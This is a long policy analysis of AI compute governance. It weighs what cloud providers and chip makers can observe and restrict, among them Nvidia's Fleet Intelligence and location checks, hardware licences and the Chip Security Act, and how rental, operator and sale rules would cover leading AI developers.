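A law also has to specify what the provider reports. It could require a report on every run above the threshold, which would give the government a complete list but also a great deal of commercially sensitive information about companies that have done nothing wrong. Or it could have providers keep the information and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Heim and colleagues present this narrower version as a way to limit the loss of privacy, but the government would depend more on the provider's judgement. That is a drawback when the provider has a financial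 interest in the customer.

The last step is suspending a customer's access. Heim and colleagues stress that this needs formal rules about when a developer may use compute at a given scale, a channel between providers and regulators, and an appeals process. Without them, a provider would have to either ignore a suspicion or cut off a paying customer on its own authority.

### Withdrawing access

Heim points out that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a chip seller cannot recall a delivered chip. The provider can do this because it controls the accounts, the network and the power. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, since providers routinely do it to customers who break their terms of service.

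If a cloud provider suspends a developer that has used 16,000 H100s at 40% utilization for 45 days, the developer will have received about 2.5 × 10^25 operations and will get no more from those chips. If the developer had instead bought the chips and used them at the same rate for four years, it would get about 8 × 10^26 operations, enough for eight training runs at the 10^26 threshold.

A provider also has milder options, such as refusing extra capacity, slowing a job down, or pausing it while someone investigates. An export licence can attach conditions to a sale, but the seller has no comparable way to adjust how the chips run from day to day. Cloud rules are therefore better suited to cases where the government is unsure about a customer, because mistakes are easier to correct. A customer paused by mistake can resume work, although a pause of several weeks could still cost it millions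 of dollars.

Withdrawal, though, only stops a developer from using one provider's chips. Developers regularly save copies of partly trained models, and a developer that had stored a copy elsewhere could continue training with another provider that did not know or care about the suspension. To prevent this, providers would need to tell each other about suspensions, or the government would need to order all providers to suspend the developer at the same time. A developer that had already finished training could also run the model on far fewer chips than it had used to train it.

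Heim and colleagues say that providers also can't currently cut off a specific model, as opposed to an account, without looking at the customer's code or data. If a developer trains new models and serves its existing ones from the same provider, the provider may be able to separate the two if they run on different machines. Otherwise, stopping a dangerous experiment could also shut down a service that many people and businesses use, and officials would hesitate to order that.

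### What the provider misses

Even a cooperative provider with excellent records knows little about what makes a model dangerous. It can't tell from power and traffic readings whether a model is training on novels or viral genetic sequences. This was a problem for Executive Order 14110, which had separate reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The provider also doesn't know what the developer wants the model for, whether anyone has tested it, or what the tests found. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently verify such details without direct access to code and data, and they consider such access unacceptable.

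A customer can also divide a run among several providers, as money launderers split a deposit to stay below a bank's reporting limit. For example, a developer could rent 32,000 H100s from one provider for 45 days, then move the half-trained model to a second provider and do the same there. Each provider would supply about 4.9 × 10^25 operations, while the full run would take nearly 10^26. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. Both providers would see a customer using 32,000 chips at once, which is unusual enough to justify asking the customer about it.

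They also argue that splitting becomes impractical if the threshold is just above the size of today's largest models. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers, each with an enormous cluster, to stay below the threshold at every one. This is convincing for a developer at the frontier, but less so for one that only wants to build a model somewhat above the threshold, since three providers are enough for a run of 2 × 10^26. If the threshold stays fixed as the frontier moves up, more and more developers will be in that position. Sharing records among providers would help, but competition authorities might object to providers exchanging information about their customers. Rahman and Tajdari add that this defence requires each provider to recognise training on its own machines.

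Encryption and confidential computing further limit what a provider can see. Cloud companies have long encrypted files in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing processes the data in a protected part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read, so it stays hidden from the provider during the computation. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from Intel and AMD support it. It hides the customer's code, data and model, but the provider can still see how many chips are used, for how long and with how much electricity, and can work out an upper limit on the size of a run.

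Inference is harder to oversee than training. A training run typically involves one large, identifiable customer that commits to a long job. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that inference arrives as a high volume of small requests, many of them generated by software, so a check designed for a few big contracts doesn't carry over. If a provider rents chips to a developer that runs a chatbot, it can identify the developer but not the chatbot's users, who could misuse the model without ever renting a chip. If the provider itself sells access to models, it has the users' accounts, but there may be millions of them, and each request is tiny.

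This gap has become more important because developers can now get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari describes a case in which a system trained with 10^24 operations matches one trained with 10^26 by using more compute for inference. The system with less training would be a hundred times below the US reporting threshold that applied in 2024. It would also be below the 10^25 training operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

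Ansari also rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that some commercial product already existed for fifteen of them. But these are ready for use only where whoever runs the model cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a state-level operator determined to defeat it. For inference, a provider can therefore help to identify large commercial customers, but it will not catch most individual misuse.

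### Confidentiality and the constitution

Cloud companies promise confidentiality even to their rivals. Anthropic, for example, can rent from Google only if it trusts Google not to look at its work. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes the three largest providers' promises. Microsoft denies its staff access to customers' data by default and states that it builds no back doors for governments. Amazon lets customers hold their own encryption keys and has designed its confidential computing system so that no Amazon operator can get in. Google offers hardware that encrypts data during processing. If the law forced providers to break these promises, customers might move to foreign providers or build their own data centres, leaving the regulator with less information than before.

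The objection is much weaker against a duty to report billing records. Google already knows how many chips Anthropic rents from it, so reporting the number would inform the government without giving Google any new information. Requiring providers to verify a developer's declaration would bring back the problem of Google questioning a rival about its plans. A regulator could avoid this by having the developer and the provider file the declaration and the usage figures separately with the government, so that only officials compare the two.

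Lu's main concern is the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies to private companies only when they act on the government's behalf. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that Google was therefore not a government agent when it scanned its users' files for such images. By analogy, a rule requiring cloud providers to report large training runs they already knew about would probably be safe. A rule requiring them to search customers' data for dangerous projects, which they have no business reason to do, could make them government agents and subject those searches to the Fourth Amendment.

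Workload classification falls between these cases. Providers already collect power and network readings for their own purposes, which favours the regulator. But a classifier built only because a statute required it would be harder to describe as ordinary business.

Privacy protection also depends on the type of information. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. It had already ruled the same way on bank records. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer buys and its usage logs similarly. She argues that encrypted files are different because encrypting them is a deliberate step to keep the provider out. Courts disagree on whether customers give up this protection when they accept a provider's terms of service.

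The U.S. Supreme Court strengthened this distinction in *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), holding six to three that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. The Court compared location history to emails and documents that "a user reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), sees the decision as groundwork for protecting a broad range of material stored in the cloud, although the ruling covers only location data. The older decisions on phone and bank records still stand. The analogy to training data and model weights is imperfect because they are a company's property, not a record of someone's private life, but they resemble stored documents more than a bill.

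Lu's First Amendment argument is about the right not to speak. Courts generally allow the government to require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. The date and size of a training run fit that description, but a provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers does not. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required reports on models with certain malicious capabilities, but it did not explain who would assess those capabilities or how. Lu thinks courts could apply stricter review to a requirement to report such judgements.

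Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way and the courts never settled the question. Some scholars reply that such software is a tool, not an expression of ideas. This argument is less certain than her argument about searches. Under either one, though, a general order to weaken encryption for every customer would be hard to justify, because so few customers train large models.

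| | Billing records | Machine readings | Customer content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Name, payment, chips, hours | Power, network traffic, chip activity | Code, training data, model weights |
| Who has it now | Every provider | Many providers, in varying detail | The customer, often in encrypted form |
| What a regulator could learn | Who is renting, and the largest run possible | Whether the job is probably training, and a closer estimate of its size | What the model is learning and what it is for |
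| How a customer could mislead | Hide behind another company | Disguise the job, at a cost in speed | Encrypt it |
| Legal risk in the United States | Low, according to Lu | Unsettled | High, especially if providers must decrypt |

Reporting could also conflict with other countries' privacy laws. An American provider that reported on its European customers to Washington could face the same legal objections that led the EU's highest court to strike down two earlier agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues answer that data protection law mainly protects individuals, whereas these customers are large companies. They also suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, which would then share information with the United States under an agreement.

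Lu acknowledges that her advice has a drawback, because the information that is easiest to demand is not the most closely related to danger. Of two customers with identical bills, one could be training a translation system and the other a tool for designing pathogens. Confidential computing may eventually offer a way around this. The same hardware that hides a customer's data can produce a signed statement about the computation, so a developer could prove that it had run a required safety test without showing anyone the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described these techniques as not yet fully validated in commercial use. A cloud provider could offer them but could not create them alone, because the chip maker has to build the necessary features into the processor.

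## What can a chip maker see, and what can it stop?

A chip maker has the most information and the most power just before it delivers an order. It knows who is buying, and it can refuse the sale or attach conditions. Once the chips have left, the maker usually learns little about them unless they send reports back. Some of Nvidia's chips now do, and Congress may soon require something similar for exports. But no company yet sells an AI chip that counts its own computation for a regulator, or one that stops working when a government licence runs out.

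### What sales records contain

Suppose Nvidia sells 8,000 GPUs to a server builder. Nvidia records the builder's name, its billing and delivery addresses, the chip model, the price and the date. The builder puts eight GPUs in each server and sells 600 of the servers to a cloud company in Malaysia. The other 400 go to a reseller, which splits them among a dozen customers. Nvidia probably hears about the cloud company, since a customer of that size is likely to want technical help, but it may never hear about the reseller's customers. No company has a full list of the buyers, because each seller knows only its own customers.

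A billing address can also mislead, because a company can receive the invoice in one country and the servers in another, often for ordinary tax or accounting reasons. Customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8% of Nvidia's revenue to 22% in the years after US export controls began, according to J.P. Morgan figures reported by NDTV Profit, and Nvidia stopped publishing the number in July 2025. An increase that large gives an investigator a reason to look at the buyers, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

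Bloomberg found servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The server builder Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped them to a Malaysian customer, which remains unnamed. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs. The chips should have stayed in Malaysia, but apparently even its government did not have a full list of buyers.

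A law could close some of these gaps by requiring every seller to record each chip's serial number and next owner in a central registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy of twenty mechanisms, rates such a registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Smugglers would not record their transfers, but the last recorded owner would have to produce the chips or explain where they went. In the Gigabyte case, officials would have had the Malaysian customer's name from the start.

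Where a developer owns its data centre and no cloud provider can check its figures, sales records support only a rough estimate. A buyer of 16,000 H100s could perform at most about 5 × 10^26 operations in a year, five times SB 53's threshold. The seller can tell the regulator that this buyer could train a model above the threshold, but not whether it has done so or has spent the year running models for customers.

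### Refusing a sale

The US government keeps an Entity List of organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. A chip maker can keep a longer no-sell list, adding customers that have lied about a destination or whose owners it cannot identify. But the list blocks only the companies it names, and a smuggler can register a new one in an afternoon. For the list to work, server builders and resellers also have to apply it, which the chip maker can make a condition of supplying them.

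Lowyat.NET reports that Nvidia restricted sales beyond its direct customers by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as US controls tightened. Such an instruction is quick and simple to follow, but it treats every buyer in those countries alike. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a Malaysian hub. He supports extra safeguards but worries about "vilifying an entire region", since customers that had already passed his company's background checks now face another layer of compliance. A reseller that vets its own customers can know them much better than the chip maker does.

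A chip maker also has influence after a sale, because cloud companies need new chips every year or two to stay competitive. The threat of refusing their next order gives them a reason to use the last one responsibly. The threat is weaker against a buyer that needs only one large cluster, and it doesn't work against a shell company set up for a single purchase. Refusing an order is also expensive for the seller. At the 2024 price of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, turning away an order for 16,000 H100s would have cost Nvidia $400 million to $512 million in revenue.

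### Nvidia's 50% condition

In November 2026 Nvidia used this influence to control whom other companies' data centres serve. CNBC reported on 17 November, citing two people familiar with private communications, that Nvidia would not sell to customers that rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* also cites an earlier Financial Times report that Nvidia had verbally advised data-centre customers to direct at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients in future contracts.

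This condition makes a chip maker police cloud use, but Nvidia's sales records cannot show whether a cloud company complies. Nvidia must take the company's word for it or ask to inspect its rental records, and the company must know who its clients are. If a Chinese developer rents through a Singapore subsidiary and the cloud company does not check who owns the subsidiary, it will give Nvidia a wrong answer in good faith. The condition therefore adds a penalty, the loss of future chips, but tells Nvidia little, and it works only as well as the cloud company's know-your-customer checks.

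A percentage is also a poor measure of risk. A cloud company with 40,000 H100s could rent 16,000 of them to one Chinese developer and comply, because that is only 40% of its chips. Those 16,000 chips could perform the 90-day run described earlier, about 4.9 × 10^25 operations. A cloud company with 1,000 H100s that rented out 600 would break the condition, although its Chinese customers would get only about one twenty-seventh as many chips.

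Nvidia may have chosen a percentage because it was easy to state in a sales meeting, or to keep customers that depended partly on Chinese business. Neither reason has much to do with dangerous training runs. A regulator could instead limit the compute each client receives. Nobody voted on Nvidia's condition, and a customer that disputes the count has no official body to appeal to.

Within ten days, some companies that sell Nvidia chips had gone further, telling specialist cloud companies (neoclouds) that they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese clients, according to another CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A new US rule had just begun to require licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power, but the sellers' ban also covers small amounts,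 which the rule allows. This is a predictable problem with making sellers responsible for their customers' customers. The seller faces the legal risk but cannot see the rental contracts, so it finds it safest to refuse everyone who might cause trouble.

Since the rule took effect, the sudden change has also put thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips up for sale, many of them first meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Each resale adds another owner whose identity Nvidia may not know.

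### What Nvidia learns after delivery

After a sale, a chip maker gets information about its chips irregularly, through warranty claims, requests for help and software downloads. Nvidia also sends people to customers' sites to confirm that products are where they should be. A visit gives an accurate count for that day, but it can't show whether the owner moved the chips a week later.

Nvidia now has a more regular source of information in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-centre owners. The service was optional when Nvidia described it in December 2025, and the company said then that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the service compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, to help combat smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that partners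 already had to join to keep their official partner status.

The owner installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, utilisation, memory traffic and faults, and sends this data to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the agent is read-only, and has published its code so that customers can see what it collects. The agent cannot change how a chip works or switch it off.

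Fleet Intelligence also checks whether a chip is genuine and whether anyone has altered its firmware, the basic software built into it. In this process, called attestation, the chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a secret key tied to that chip. Nvidia's server compares the measurement with the correct value and returns a pass or a fail, every day or on demand. The service supports attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on Hopper, the H100's generation, so millions of older chips can take part only in the weaker checks.

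Nvidia says more than 100,000 GPUs use Fleet Intelligence. That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped by October 2025, and it has shipped many more since. The new requirement should raise the number, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for customers that don't comply.

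### Verifying a chip's location

Fleet Intelligence judges location partly from latency, the time a message takes to travel between the chip's server and another computer, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In the stronger form of this method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close.

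Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would need at least 25 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip in Johor look further away than it is, which could cause a false alarm, but it can't make a chip in Shanghai look closer.

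The taxonomy reports an estimate that a few dozen trusted servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. It rates the software version as near-term, and Nvidia's use of latency since then suggests that a basic version is ready now, at least for customers that cooperate. A tamper-resistant version built into the hardware still needs research.

Researchers at CSET estimate the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is usually what an export control official wants to know, but not to reliably tell Johor from Singapore or one data centre from another in the same city.

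Location reporting also requires the chip's operator to install Nvidia's agent. A smuggler will not do this, so diverted chips will appear as missing reports, not as locations in China. To notice a missing report, Nvidia needs to know which serial numbers should be reporting from each site, which brings back the problem of incomplete sales records. Chips can also stop reporting for legitimate reasons. If 2% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre were off for repair, 200 chips would fail to report, and somebody would have to find out whether they were under repair or had been diverted. Even when a chip does report its location, that does not show who is using it remotely.

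### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would do this as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion on 3 December 2026, which was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of 5 December, the act was likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

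In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him during technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is better evidence that it thought some kind of tracking was feasible.

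The bill would require less than the argument about tracking suggests. A version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies send abroad or move within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware, or a periodic inspection or inventory at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose the mechanism, using only techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. So the bill would not require new circuitry or cover chips that stay in the United States.

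Rehman, a blogger who describes the post as a non-lawyer's reading of the bill, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so owners could prepare for an inspection. A company that had sold half its servers could borrow others for the day. Serial number checks would make this harder, since the company would need to bring back the same machines. Surprise visits would be better still, but a small agency can't make many of them. Latency checks can cover thousands of sites every day, and inspectors can find chips that never report, so Commerce would do well to require both.

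### Metering a chip's use

A usage meter would record how much computation a chip performs, so a regulator would no longer have to guess at utilisation. The activity counters already on an H100 could serve as the basis for one. In the earlier example of 16,000 H100s, each chip's meter would show about 3.1 × 10^21 operations after 90 days, and adding up the readings would give the total.

The counters are hard to trust because Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. The taxonomy considers them the cheapest way to build a meter but the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. It describes two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works. The other seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors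 every instruction and all the data going in and out. The sealed design is easier to protect, but all of the chip's traffic would have to pass through the second processor, and no published work has measured how much this would slow the chip down.

Neither design exists as a working product. The taxonomy rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", its label for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It also does not specify who should read the meter. Nvidia could collect the totals and pass them to a government, but then it would have a detailed record of every customer's activity, including customers that design competing chips. Sending the totals straight to a regulator would avoid this.

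Even a perfect meter would count operations without identifying the model or the user. To check the total against a developer's declaration, a regulator would have to know which 16,000 chips worked together and who rented them. In a rented data centre, only the provider knows this. A meter is more useful where a developer owns its chips, because sales records give only a loose upper limit on the number of operations, while a meter would give an actual count.

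Nvidia may already collect enough data to tell roughly how its chips are being used. The readings Fleet Intelligence collects overlap with those researchers have used to distinguish training from other work. Nvidia presents them as maintenance data, but if a government asked for them, they could indicate, for example, that a site in Malaysia with 16,000 enrolled GPUs had probably been training one large model for three months. They would not show who the model was for.

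### Licences that expire

A renewable licence would let the chip maker or the government stop a customer after the work has begun, as a cloud provider already can. A small security processor on the chip would hold the digitally signed licence. The chip would run normally as long as someone with the right key kept renewing the licence, and would slow down or stop when it expired.

In one design from the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. Without licences, 16,000 H100s would do the work of 160. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to switch on later. The security blocks described above could also enforce a licence. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%.

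The length of the licence determines how fast a government could act. If the government stopped renewing 30-day licences, the owner of those 16,000 chips could perform at most another 1.6 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. With one-year licences, the owner could perform up to about 2 × 10^26, enough to finish a very large model. Short licences are riskier for honest users, because an error or a cyberattack at the licensing office could shut down data centres around the world within weeks.

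For AI chips, this is still only a proposal. The parts that exist, such as the factory-installed keys and signed firmware that Nvidia uses for attestation, were built to assure cloud customers that their machines are secure. The taxonomy says that a licence able to withstand a hostile state needs years of research. Nvidia would also have to withdraw its commercial promise that its GPUs have no kill switches.

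Foreign buyers would object whether or not the technology worked. If Washington could switch off hospital or army computers in another country during a trade dispute, many governments would refuse to buy American chips and consider Chinese ones more seriously. Some researchers suggest requiring a majority of participating governments to approve any shutdown. According to the taxonomy, nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

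### The owner has the chip

All three mechanisms share a weakness because the owner has physical possession of the chip. Unlike a cloud customer, the buyer of a chip can open it, cut off its network connection, or take it to a laboratory. If the buyer copied the chip's secret key, another machine in Malaysia could answer location checks while the chip worked in Shanghai. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, a protected area that Intel built into its processors to hold this kind of secret.

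Supporters reply that nearly all large AI systems run in professionally operated data centres, where tampering is difficult to hide and expensive to repeat. If altering a chip took an hour, altering 16,000 would take one technician about eight working years, and each failed attempt could ruin a chip that cost around $30,000. A company running such a data centre also has employees who may reveal the tampering, outside customers, a warranty it does not want to lose, and a need to buy more chips next year.

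This is a good argument about physical attacks, but an attacker who finds a software flaw may be able to use it on every chip of the same model with almost no extra work. A disconnected chip will not receive the maker's fix. The argument also depends on the data centre's operator not trying to cheat, so it is convincing for an established cloud company in Johor but not for a facility built to hold smuggled chips.

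The taxonomy proposes making chips that reveal tampering instead of trying to make chips that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors similarly seal equipment and return later to check the seals. For AI chips, somebody would have to visit the data centres, and a government that expected a foreign state to cheat would need that state's permission to do so.

### How long new chip features would take to spread

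A feature that needs new circuitry involves a delay that a sales rule or a check on cloud customers does not. Engineers have to design it, factories have to produce it, and then the new chips have to outnumber the old ones.

Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every T months and the first chips with the feature go on sale L months after the decision to require it. By month t, capacity has grown by a factor of 2^((t−L)/T) since those first sales. The older chips' share of the total has therefore shrunk to 2^(−(t−L)/T), and the share with the feature is:

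share = 1 − 2^(−(t−L)/T)

Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubles about every seven months. Two years is a reasonable assumption for L, since the taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip mechanisms. With T = 7 months and L = 24 months, the share after three years is 1 − 2^(−12/7), or about 70%.

| Time since the decision | All new chips have the feature | Only 60% of new capacity has it | All new chips have it, but capacity doubles every 12 months |
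|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2½ years | 45% | 27% | 29% |
| 3 years | 70% | 42% | 50% |
| 4 years | 91% | 54% | 75% |

The second column of percentages is roughly what would happen if only Nvidia complied and kept its present share of chip design. Chinese-made chips would probably not carry an American feature, so the first column is too optimistic for the world as a whole. The calculation assumes that nobody retires old chips, and retirements would raise the share somewhat.

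A decision in December 2026 would thus affect the hardware in use only from December 2028. By then world capacity would have grown almost elevenfold, and none of the new chips would have the feature. A developer that wanted to avoid a meter or licence in 2029 could look for chips in this larger stock. If development took four years instead of two, the 70% mark would move from the end of 2029 to the end of 2031.

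The delay would be shorter for the largest training runs, because frontier developers usually build their biggest clusters from the newest chips. If that continued, most of those clusters might have the feature within a year of its release. But a developer trying to cheat would prefer chips without the feature, and could accept older, slower ones to keep its work private.

Software features avoid most of this. Fleet Intelligence runs on chips that Nvidia sold years before the software existed, and a location check using the keys in Blackwell chips could work on those already in data centres as soon as their owners installed it. Location verification is therefore the only one of the three mechanisms that a government could use widely in 2027.

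A sales rule applies from the next shipment. By the same formula with L = 0, chips sold under the rule would make up about 70% of all capacity after one year, but the seller would still know little about how their owners used them. Chips sold before the rule would remain exempt until they wore out.

A know-your-customer rule for cloud providers applies to both old and new chips because it relies on records that providers already keep. Providers may need a few months to collect ownership documents from existing customers, or longer if customers are slow to answer, but the rule can take effect without a new generation of chips.

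## Which AI developers would each choice reach, and which would it miss?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so other companies log what they use. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX has bought) mostly run on chips that their parent companies own, so outside cloud providers have no customer records for most of their compute. How much of frontier AI a rule covers therefore depends on whether it is triggered by selling chips, renting them out, or operating a large data centre.

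### What the largest developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
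| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Together they had about 6.13 million. The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has regularly disclosed its total, 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, which the researchers converted into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the other figures. The one for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity Anthropic had. For DeepMind, the researchers started with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumed that 69% were installed and running, and assigned 46% of those to DeepMind. They call much of this guesswork. The figure for SpaceXAI is the firmest because SpaceX has disclosed most of the chips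 in its Colossus data centres near Memphis. Even so, the model in the documentation gives 635,000 instead of 615,000.

### Rental, operation and sale

Suppose a government requires cloud providers to check and report on large outside companies that rent their chips. This rental rule would reach OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 2.93 million H100-equivalents, or 48% of the five developers' total. If the errors in the five estimates are unrelated, the true share is probably between 39% and 57%. DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI would be almost entirely outside the rule because they mostly use their own companies' chips.

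An operator rule would instead put the duty on anyone who runs a large data centre, whoever uses the chips. It would cover nearly all of the 6.13 million chips, since each one sits in a company's data centre. Microsoft would report on OpenAI, and Google on DeepMind.

A sale rule would apply when a chip maker sells chips to another company. It would cover the chips OpenAI uses, because Nvidia sold them to Microsoft, Oracle and others, though Nvidia's duty would concern those buyers, not OpenAI. It wouldn't cover Google's use of its own TPUs, because Google doesn't sell them to itself. If DeepMind ran only on TPUs, the rule would miss 26% of the total. DeepMind's share is uncertain, so the rule could miss anywhere from about 17% to 36%.

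Coverage differs by 52 percentage points between the rental rule and the operator rule, although both regulate companies that run data centres. It differs by 26 points between the rental rule and the sale rule, which regulates a different industry. How a rule is worded can therefore affect coverage more than the choice between cloud providers and chip makers.

Executive Order 14110 used more than one of these wordings. Any company with a cluster above the order's threshold had to report its existence and location, which covered Meta's machines as well as Microsoft's. But cloud providers had to report a customer's large training run only if the customer was foreign. An American developer had to report its own runs, and the order gave its cloud provider no role in checking them.

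### What changes when the count is more careful

Google also buys Nvidia chips, which make up about a quarter of the AI compute it owns. If DeepMind uses the same mix as the rest of the company, the sale rule would reach about 390,000 of DeepMind's H100-equivalents, and the DeepMind compute it misses would fall from 26% of the five developers' total to 19%.

The sale rule would also miss the Trainium chips Anthropic uses, because Amazon doesn't sell them to itself, and this widens the gap again. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips accounted for 52% of Anthropic's electrical capacity at the end of 2025. They deliver less computation per watt than the rest of its fleet, so they made up 46% of its compute, or about 545,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents TPUs from Google, but there is no separate estimate for them. Overall, the sale rule would reach at most 72% of the five developers'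 compute, close to the simple count's 74% because the two corrections nearly cancel out.

The rental rule would reach slightly more compute than it first appears to. Meta had started renting from other companies by the end of 2025, probably about 91,000 H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI thinks there is a one-in-four chance that none of this capacity was running yet. SpaceXAI may also have rented up to a tenth of its compute.

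| Developer | Reached by a rental rule | Reached by an operator rule | Reached by a sale rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | Almost none | Nearly all | About 25% |
| Anthropic | Nearly all | Nearly all | At most 54% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 9% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 10% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| All five | About 50% | Nearly all | At most 72% |

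The last column depends on how the law defines a seller. Broadcom books revenue when it delivers finished TPUs for Google, so a law that treated Broadcom as the seller would cover them. The sale rule would then miss only Anthropic's Trainium chips and reach about 91% of the total. This difference is large and growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before and equal to more than half of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

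Business deals can also change a rule's coverage even if no chips move. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2. A rental rule would have missed these chips while SpaceX used them itself, but would have covered them after the deal. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs starting in October, and has a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI.

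Meta is also becoming a bigger cloud customer. The deals it reportedly signed with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius in 2025 come to roughly $7.5 billion a year. At the price Epoch AI assumes, $1.34 per H100-equivalent per hour, that would rent about 640,000 H100-equivalents, almost two thirds of what Meta's lab used at the end of 2025. Anthropic may be moving the other way. According to Epoch AI, it planned to buy TPUs in 2026, and if those go into its own data centres, only a sale rule would cover them. The table for 2025 could therefore be badly out of date by the time a law based on it took effect.

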